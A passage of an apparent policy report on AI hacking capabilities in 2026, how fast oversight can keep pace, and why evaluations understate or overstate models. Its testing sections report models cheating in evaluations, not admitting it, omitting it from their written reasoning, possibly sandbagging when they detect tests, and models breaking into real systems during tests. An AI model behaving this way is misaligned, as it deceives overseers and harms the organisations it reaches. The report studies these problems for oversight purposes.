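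Other features of the range may have made it harder than many real networks. It was small, with none of the forgotten old systems that companies accumulate and no staff who might make mistakes. AISI also thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results. No one can calculate how the two sets of differences balance out. The safest conclusion is that the best models can defeat good protective settings on a network that no one is monitoring.

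AISI had disabled the models' safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help. The result is more relevant to someone who steals a model, bypasses its safeguards or works for the company that made it.

### Hardened targets

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 226 challenges using real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular is a security testing company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table breaks down these results and adds two other tests by Irregular.

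| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real products, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated attacks in many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The overall gain is large, but the last row and the elite row are the most relevant to defended systems. Neither model solved an elite challenge, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Skill at evasion, which means getting past security measures unnoticed, hardly changed between the two models. If that holds more widely, the risk to closely monitored systems has grown less than the range results suggest.

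OpenAI's own classification looks more alarming. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal, or if it can produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. Before release, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the released model is the first that OpenAI has placed there. This need not conflict with Irregular's finding, because a company can treat a model as Critical when it cannot show that the model is below that level, and Irregular may define "hardened" more strictly than OpenAI does.

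Some evidence comes from accidents involving real networks. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July spent about two and a half days inside its systems and carried out thousands of actions, according to Aspen Digital. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during tests over the summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. These were real intrusions into working organisations, but most are stronger evidence of weak security than of exceptional skill.

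Whether defenders would notice an attack is a separate question from how capable the models are. AISI had frontier models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems, and a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. This result covers only one product on one network, and no public test has yet tested the strongest models against an alert, well-equipped security team.

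### Flaws in real software

The most solid evidence from outside the laboratory is about finding vulnerabilities. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. By May 22, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 as real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530, of which 75 had been fixed. Aspen Digital notes that Anthropic did not release the underlying data and that several maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't write fixes quickly enough.

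The many patches released since then are easier for outsiders to see. According to the head of the NCSC, the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

A successful attack takes more than a vulnerability. One of the zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found for Irregular was in a common web browser, and the model also built an exploit for it. But Irregular had switched off one of the browser's layers of protection, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over a normally configured copy.

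*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could build exploits from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, produced working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix before users receive it therefore gives attackers time to exploit the flaw.

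### Harm at scale

For most of 2026, attacks did not increase in step with the surge in discovered software flaws. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but Martin reported no comparable rise in cyberattacks. In early November, the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months, although experts had still not seen exploitation keep pace with discovery.

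Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers had hit organisations in several sectors using agent software originally designed for testing defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The two November statements are compatible, because attackers could be using AI for attacks they would otherwise have done by hand. Both also fit NCSC's forecast in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

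Individual cases show that misuse goes beyond routine help. In May, Google stopped an attacker who had a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. In July, the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. Meserole lists groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea among those using advanced agents, along with unskilled criminals who sell AI-written ransomware. These cases show what is possible, but nobody has a reliable count of them. Human labour also remains a constraint. *Sovereign by necessity?* says attackers have to check models' work because models still overstate their findings and invent results.

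Trends in how quickly vulnerabilities are exploited and fixed are worrying but hard to attribute to AI. Aspen Digital cites a tracker showing an average of less than a day between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first known exploitation. The median time to fully fix vulnerabilities on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43. But attackers were getting faster before they had capable AI agents, and defenders may be slower simply because they have more to fix.

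Several critical vulnerabilities were disclosed in October, including the flaws in PHP, the language behind much of the web. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) guessed that repair work behind the scenes had accelerated, and saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. That may be right, but a system that copes with one such month could still fail after several.

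The low level of harm so far is also weak evidence about the newest models. The NCSC attributes the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks largely to attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, and Barry puts the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Attackers who relied on open models this autumn therefore had roughly the abilities of last spring's best closed models, none of which is known to have beaten a network like Zero Energy.

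## What it means for oversight to keep pace

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, which gives overseers some time to prepare before a hacking ability spreads beyond anyone's control. Whether that is enough depends on the length of the oversight cycle, which runs from when a capability appears to when a safeguard or rule for it takes effect. Overseers have to detect the capability, decide how to respond, act, and check that the response works.

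These stages mostly happen in sequence, so shortening the longest one can save the most time. Suppose an institution needs one month to detect a new ability, six to decide on a response, four to put it in place and one to check it. Halving the detection time through faster testing would cut the year-long cycle by two weeks, while halving the decision time would cut it by three months.

### Three senses of keeping pace

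People who say that oversight is or isn't keeping pace may be judging whether institutions know what current models can do, whether they decide before harm occurs, or whether their safeguards match the risk. An institution can do one of these and fail at the others.

Britain's AI Security Institute is mostly able to find out what frontier models can do, as long as developers give it access. But it cannot delay a release or require a safeguard, so a developer or another part of government must decide whether to act on a worrying result.

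In June 2026, the US government had the opposite problem. It acted quickly, but its measure was poorly suited to the risk. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government forced the company to disable both, as *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported. The government issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer.

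Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbreak exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have known more than it put in the letter.

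Under the order, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access, but some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept an older preview version of Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). After two weeks, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*). The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

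Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export* that by then Anthropic had worked with regulators on a new classifier, a filter that recognises and blocks attempts to exploit vulnerabilities. The classifier took 19 days, which is still very fast, though the blunter measure before it had taken effect at once and shut out defenders along with everyone else. It probably helped that US officials, the British institute and private testers had all worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch, although their thousands of hours of testing had not settled whether the safeguards were good enough.

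### How much changes during a cycle

A measure that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months. The table applies this formula to four kinds of cycle. A doubling time of 4.2 months is close to recent estimates for both coding and hacking. In November 2025, the British institute estimated a doubling time of eight months for hacking.

| Length of cycle | Growth if d = 4.2 months | Growth if d = 8 months |
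|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Six-monthly report | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Annual revision | 7.2 times | 2.8 times |
| Three-year law | about 380 times | about 23 times |

The two columns barely differ for a 30-day review, but they differ by a factor of more than 16 for a three-year law. Besides being faster, a short cycle therefore works about equally well whichever growth rate is right. The bottom row is too uncertain to serve as a forecast, but it shows the risk of writing today's test scores into a law that will take effect in three years.

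The formula can also be rearranged to find how long the cycle can last. If an overseer can accept growth by a factor of k between the test and the safeguard, the limit is d × log₂(k) months. For 50% growth, that is about two and a half months at the faster rate and a little under five at the slower one.

Fixed schedules add a further delay. If reviews are annual, an ability that appears at a random time waits six months on average for the next one, and an ability that appears the day after a review waits a year. Yearly publications can also become outdated quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), released in February, drew on evidence published before December 2025 and found that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. In April, METR put the 80% time horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at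 3.1 hours.

The findings on cyberattacks became outdated just as quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks without human help and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack, according to TechInformed. By the end of July, Mythos Preview had completed a long simulated attack, and Sysdig had reported its autonomous ransomware case. The statements were reasonable given the evidence at the time, but a policymaker who relied on them in August would have been badly out of date.

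### Why growth in ability is not growth in risk

The risk from a model depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Those depend on who can use the model, what they want, and how well their targets defend themselves. None of these factors has to change when a test score does, so a model whose time horizon has doubled is not twice as dangerous. Defenders also get better tools from the same progress.

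Risk can grow more slowly than measured capability. GPT-6 Astra far outscored its predecessor in Irregular's tests but was hardly better at evading detection, so the risk to a closely monitored network may have grown less than the scores did.

Risk can also grow much faster. For the ten-step attack described earlier, raising the success rate of each step from 50% to 80%, a 60% increase, makes the whole attack about 110 times as likely to work. Much of the danger may therefore arise within a narrow range of ability, where a model goes from usually failing to finish an attack to usually succeeding. An annual review could miss the whole transition. The growth factors in the table show how quickly a test result goes out of date, but overseers need separate evidence about access, attackers and defences to judge what that means for risk.

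### Older accounts of the problem

Scholars worried about the speed of oversight long before frontier models existed. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

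To keep control possible, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct after a mistake, keeping several options open, and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) goes further and questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and who holds power.

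Collingridge assumed that a technology slowly becomes harder to change as society comes to depend on it, which fits frontier models only in part. A closed model stays under its developer's control after release, and Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone, though not without disrupting customers who relied on it. A developer loses control of an open-weight model on the day it releases the weights. New models also arrive every few months, so overseers get repeated chances to apply what they learned from the last one.

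A second account concerns the speed of law. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on what its editors call the pacing problem. In the introduction, Andrew Askland explains that lawmakers writing privacy rules describe an information technology as it exists at the time, and the technology then changes until their wording no longer covers it. Askland thinks the harm is substantial, because courts and regulators cannot apply a sound principle well if they misunderstand the facts.

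AI policy suffers from both Collingridge's dilemma and Marchant's pacing problem. The dilemma is that a legislature would not know what to prohibit, even if it could pass a law overnight. Better evidence helps with this. Faster procedures help with the pacing problem, in which a legislature knows exactly what to prohibit but takes years to pass the law.

Bengio and colleagues describe a third version, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may impose rules that are useless or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed to harm. Waiting may not even produce conclusive evidence, since a careful study of one model can appear after newer models have replaced it.

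If-then commitments can reduce this delay. A company, or in principle a government, promises in advance to apply a certain safeguard if a model shows a certain ability. Once the ability appears, only detection, action and checking remain. In the year-long example above, this would save six months. Whoever makes the promise still has to choose the right ability and the right safeguard, and according to TechInformed, Bengio and colleagues found limited real-world evidence that company frameworks built on such promises work.

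### Amodei's argument that institutions will lag

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known recent case that government is too slow in an essay of June 2026. In the essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. AI capabilities double within months.
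2. Institutions take years to act.
3. Harm follows soon after capability.
4. Institutions will therefore fail to prevent the harm unless they change.

Amodei expects AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He worries that even the policies now under discussion are at least a year behind. At the doubling times in the table, a year means growth by a factor of 2.8 to 7.2.

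He does not think failure is inevitable. In his view, Mythos Preview made the risks undeniable and left policymakers unusually willing to act. He wants a law that requires independent testing and lets the government block dangerous releases, roughly as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said this went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That suspicion is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but most of the evidence about its premises comes from outside Anthropic.

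The first premise is the best supported, at least for coding and hacking tasks with a clear test of success. Amodei relies on scaling laws, which relate a model's ability to the computing power that goes into it. Scaling laws alone don't show how many months or years an improvement will take, because that depends on how quickly companies add computing power. The doubling times that METR and the British institute measured are more direct evidence.

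### How slowly institutions act

Recent events show that the second premise does not always hold. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Less than three weeks later, the intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned that advanced models could surpass current security expertise within months (The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026)). The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came three days after launch.

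None of these fast actions needed a new statute, because officials either used powers they already had or asked for voluntary cooperation. The export order was also easy to apply because it targeted a single American company whose models ran on computers the company controlled, and the same order would not have worked on an open-weight model.

Acting fast under old powers also has drawbacks. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so an export order was poorly suited to fixing a faulty safeguard, and it cut off a European cyber defence agency's access. The letter did not explain the concern, so Anthropic had little basis for working out what would satisfy the government. Deciding quickly saved little time overall, because finding a better solution took most of the 19 days.

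Legislatures are slower, though some move faster than others. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois between 2025 and early 2026. These laws govern what companies must disclose, which is easier to agree on than rules for their other conduct. Congress has passed nothing like the binding regime he wants.

The second premise therefore holds for creating new binding duties but not for using existing powers, which weakens the conclusion. A legislature may take three years to set up a regulator, but the regulator can then act on each new model in weeks. Similarly, aviation lawmakers set an agency's powers, and the agency decides on each aircraft. Slow legislation becomes a serious problem if the powers arrive too late or the law defines the technology too narrowly.

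Amodei warns against narrow rules, drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework. When a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, he writes, the ones that turn out to matter least can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The 95% is an impression rather than a measurement. A company can rewrite its framework when this happens, but a statute would be much harder to change. For this reason he opposed legislating too early, and in 2025 he preferred transparency laws that would gather evidence for stricter rules later.

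### How closely harm follows capability

The third premise matters more than the doubling time for anyone trying to act before harm occurs. If harm at scale comes L months after a capability appears, a cycle shorter than L months is fast enough, no matter how fast test scores rise. L varies greatly between kinds of harm.

Ordinary criminals seem to lag behind frontier capabilities by several months or more, because they depend largely on cheap models and ready-made attack tools, which take time to appear. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks only from September 2026. A six-month oversight cycle that began with Mythos Preview in April would have ended in October, which is barely in time, since open models were reaching similar abilities around then. An annual cycle would have been too late.

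For accidents inside AI companies, L can be zero, as in July's break-in at Hugging Face, where the test itself caused the harm. Safeguards against this kind of event have to be in place before anyone knows exactly what the model can do. For theft by a foreign government, L falls in between, because a capable thief could use a stolen model at once but might take months to obtain it.

The premise is too strong for most criminal misuse so far, but it is accurate for accidents in testing. L may also shrink, because attackers who already have agent software can plug in a better model as soon as one is available. The next improvement could therefore spread faster than the last.

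### Whether organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a general reason to expect a long delay between capability and effect. They call advanced AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of social change depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

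Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Amodei agrees about this bottleneck and says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. They all want to make trials faster, but they disagree more about how far AI will overcome such bottlenecks.

Cyberattack is a hard case for the idea that organisations set the pace, because criminals don't face the constraints that slow down a hospital, which has to satisfy regulators, train its staff and answer for its mistakes. An attacker needs nobody's permission and can let an agent fail against 99 companies if it succeeds against the hundredth. Kapoor and colleagues also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own project, expert reviewers firmly rejected the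 research papers that AI agents produced. But this chasm gives little protection against hacking, because an exploit either works or it doesn't.

This view explains some of what happened in 2026. The discovery of software flaws surged months before anyone saw a rise in attacks, and attackers still had to check their models' work by hand. Criminal groups have habits and limited staff like other organisations, but they have fewer reasons to wait than a hospital does.

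In cybersecurity, the slow pace of human and organisational change holds back defenders more than attackers. Some open-source maintainers, for example, could not keep up with Anthropic's reports of vulnerabilities. This bottleneck makes AI's effects slower and more manageable in other fields, but it may make them more dangerous in cybersecurity.

Kapoor and colleagues' recommendations are consistent with this. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For software flaws, that means measuring the oversight cycle until the hospital, bank or water company that needs a patch or government warning has acted on it, because only then does it take effect. For many of these organisations, this is the slowest stage.

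## Why tests fall behind the models

A water company can only act on a warning once someone has found out what the newest models can do. This detection is the first stage of the oversight cycle, and it relies on tests that understate a model's abilities when they include too few hard tasks and can overstate them when the model cheats. Overseers therefore can't correct their figures by adding a standard safety margin.

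### Running out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

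AISI reached the same limit in cybersecurity. Its longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit.

A saturated test gives only a lower bound on a model's time horizon, because finding where the fitted curve crosses 50% requires both tasks the model solves and tasks it fails. If a model solves everything up to 12 hours, a curve that drops steeply at 30 hours fits the results about as well as one that drops at 3,000. The newsletter Understanding AI gives this as the reason METR's first interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. It also quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

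Even a perfect score on six tasks gives only a loose lower bound on a model's ability. A model that could solve 61% of all cyber tasks of that length would solve all six about one time in 20 if they were chosen at random. A small share of tasks can also shift the estimate substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR (2026) found that leaving them out lowered Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon by 40%, although the high scores on them seemed legitimate.

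METR's time horizon estimates may also be too high for models near the upper limit of its task set. Errors in the listed task lengths mix easier tasks with harder ones, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length. For the strongest models, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Correcting for this might lower their horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

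A lower bound on a model's capability can show that the model has passed a danger level and needs a safeguard. But to release the model without the safeguard, a developer needs to show that it is still below that level, which a lower bound can't do.

### Time, money and access

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon. The thousand or so runs should take about a day. Staff spend most of the remaining time setting up access, using a small practice set to choose a suitable harness, and restarting runs when the equipment or a task breaks. Several people then check the runs that look like cheating. METR doesn't have the capacity to do this for every model. GPT-5.5 was one of the two strongest models AISI had tested for hacking, but METR's May update listed it among the models without a published time horizon.

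According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers, and the developer caps how much they can use it, so they reach the cap before they can finish a large test. A tester with four days for two weeks' work is likely to skip tuning the harness or reading transcripts, since these take the most human time, but skipping them makes the result much less reliable.

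Harder cyber tests also need serious, unpublished flaws (zero-days), which are scarce. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test in which models had to find and exploit such flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy zero-days at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Fifty of them would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, up to half the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. Each would become much less useful for testing once somebody published or patched it.

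Tests cost more to run as their tasks get longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task with the time the task takes a person. When the human time doubled, the tokens needed rose by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2. If the length of tasks models can complete grows sevenfold in a year and test tasks lengthen to match, each task will need about four to seven times as many tokens, though falling prices should offset some of the added cost.

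Week-long tasks already need billions of tokens. At the price AISI paid to run Opus 4.6 on its cyber range, a billion tokens cost about $850. Six attempts at each of 100 such tasks, at a billion tokens per attempt, would therefore cost around half a million dollars per model. A large developer could easily afford that for every release, but most outside testers could not.

### How hard the testers try

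Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, partly by giving it enough tokens, good tools and a suitable harness. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation.

AISI measured how models' results changed as it raised the token limit in steps. About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks went unsolved until models had at least ten million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which are also the most relevant to danger.

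For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the 80% cyber horizon from about two hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the limit also affects the measured rate of progress. Over the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster at the higher limit. That difference would shorten the doubling time in AISI's February estimate from 4.7 months to about three.

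Extra tokens don't improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Tests with small token budgets are therefore especially likely to understate hacking ability.

AISI recommends publishing a curve that shows how the score changes with the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound. METR (2026) similarly argues that a measure has to account for spending wherever more spending brings large gains. The relevant budget depends on the attacker, because a test that costs $85 per attempt is a poor guide to what a government could do with $85,000.

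### Cheating

A model cheats when it reaches the goal by a route the task forbids or was never meant to allow. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI says suggests that it depends more on the details of training than on raw ability.

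Undetected cheating can inflate a model's score, so the score is no longer a lower bound on what the model can do. When testers do catch cheating, they still have to decide how to count it. In June, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted such attempts as failures and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is wide because this left no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

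None of these choices is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, but nobody saw it do so. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-run trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

Testers can't rely on asking models whether they cheated. In AISI's experiments, models often failed to admit cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses another AI model to search for cheating, but that model can miss cases, so people also review the transcripts behind every capability result AISI publishes. This review delays results, and shorter testing windows leave less time for it.

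### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability. Some also reason about how to respond. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more cooperatively than it otherwise would.

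If a model detects that it is being tested, a low score on a test of skill is ambiguous, because the model may be holding back. A high score is still good evidence if the testers have ruled out cheating, since a model can't produce a working exploit without the skill to do so. On a test of conduct, good behaviour is ambiguous, because the model may behave well only when it detects a test. Repeating the test would measure its behaviour under test more precisely, but would not show whether it behaves the same way elsewhere.

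More realistic tests could be harder for models to recognize as tests, but realism also has drawbacks. AISI left internet access on in some cyber tests to match what a real attacker could do, which also gave the models a route to real systems. Researchers also set up honeypots, staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI's summary of its May 2026 study of oversight, reports that the experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether honeypot results mean much.

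In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's visible misconduct partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it and would probably have caught worse. METR might worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think ordinary testing before release can settle the matter, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

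### Monitoring is getting harder too

If tests before release leave doubts, overseers can watch models while they work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly use a second AI model as the monitor. It reads the first model's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) or both.

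In May, AISI concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked. But they depended on features that might not last, such as models reasoning in readable text and having limited ability to game tests. AISI identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. It warned that some losses could go unnoticed because many of the relevant features were not routinely tracked.

AISI then began tracking these features in its tests of unreleased models. On December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of them were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Monitors can still catch misconduct, but a developer that relies on monitoring to argue that its current model is safe can't assume the same argument will hold for the next one.

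OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain the trend by measuring how well models perform without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. A model that can solve a problem silently leaves less for a monitor to read, and one that controls its written reasoning could omit anything incriminating. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. Models got better at silent reasoning as they got better at predicting text, and reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they wrote. These changes come from ordinary ways of improving a model, so developers can't avoid them without giving something up.

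In AISI's cheating tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought can miss the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules.

### What money and access can fix

Better funding and access would largely solve the problems of short testing windows, shared connections and small token budgets. More funding would also pay for harder tests, though these may not stay hard for long. The newest models can already beat Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which could keep them difficult for longer because testers could strengthen the defenders as models improve instead of building a new network each time.

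Testing during training would ease the rush before release by giving evaluators time to build suitable tools and find the areas that need most attention. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a model with aims its developers didn't intend could already do harm during training or internal tests. Early testing can't replace a final test, because a later version of the same model can be much more capable, as Mythos Preview was. It also depends on developers giving evaluators access to unfinished models, which they currently do only by choice.

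Automation can help evaluators do more in limited time. AISI has released a tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough, and another that helps people follow an agent's work. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation that needs five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But 20 runs, cut off at one million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. Short runs like these could therefore show which models need a full test. They work less well for predicting which new tasks a model will be able to do, and those tasks might include a new kind of hacking.

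Evaluators can also ask for less precision. France's AI evaluation institute advises testers with limited resources to start from the decision a result will inform and to begin with light tests, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Often a bound on capability is enough for the decision. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated the most OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months and asked whether that would be enough to cause the harms it was worried about. If the answer is no, the models' exact time horizon doesn't matter, and the conclusion still covers models released a few months later.

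METR based its bound partly on the time-horizon trend, so a sudden jump like the one in AISI's hacking results could invalidate it. Saturated tests weaken the method further because they don't give the projection a reliable starting point.

### What needs new science

More money would not enable evaluators to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, or keep monitors effective against a model that can reason silently. It would help somewhat with cheating, because people can currently catch much of it if they have enough time, but AISI expects that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect. Training models not to cheat would be a better solution. Developers have known about the problem for more than a year without eliminating it, however, so this may be difficult.

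Researchers are also trying to interpret a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, which could reveal things its written reasoning leaves out. In May, AISI judged that such newer methods were not yet mature enough to make up for the potential loss of oversight.

Developers can slow that loss while the research continues. IAPS wants policymakers to ensure that models' reasoning stays readable. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, which means not penalising a model for what it writes there. Such a penalty could teach a model to hide its intentions while still acting on them. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether developers will move to designs that do all their reasoning internally. If developers do, evaluators will lose one of the best sources of evidence about what a model is trying to do.

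## Whether company safety structures lag behind

Test results protect people only if someone with authority acts on them, and for a frontier model that person is usually an executive at the company that built it. Critics argue that the companies' decision procedures have fallen behind their technology, and the events of 2026 support much of this. In the year's best-documented incident, however, OpenAI already had monitoring that would have caught the problem but had not applied it to the tests that went wrong.

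### How a developer decides

Before using or releasing a model, a company runs the capability tests that its safety framework calls for. An internal group reviews the results and the planned safeguards, and executives then decide whether to go ahead, under the board's oversight.

At Anthropic, executives hold most of the power. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, the company's experts draft a Risk Report on its models and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. The board learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. The two executives need both bodies' approval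 only if their case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

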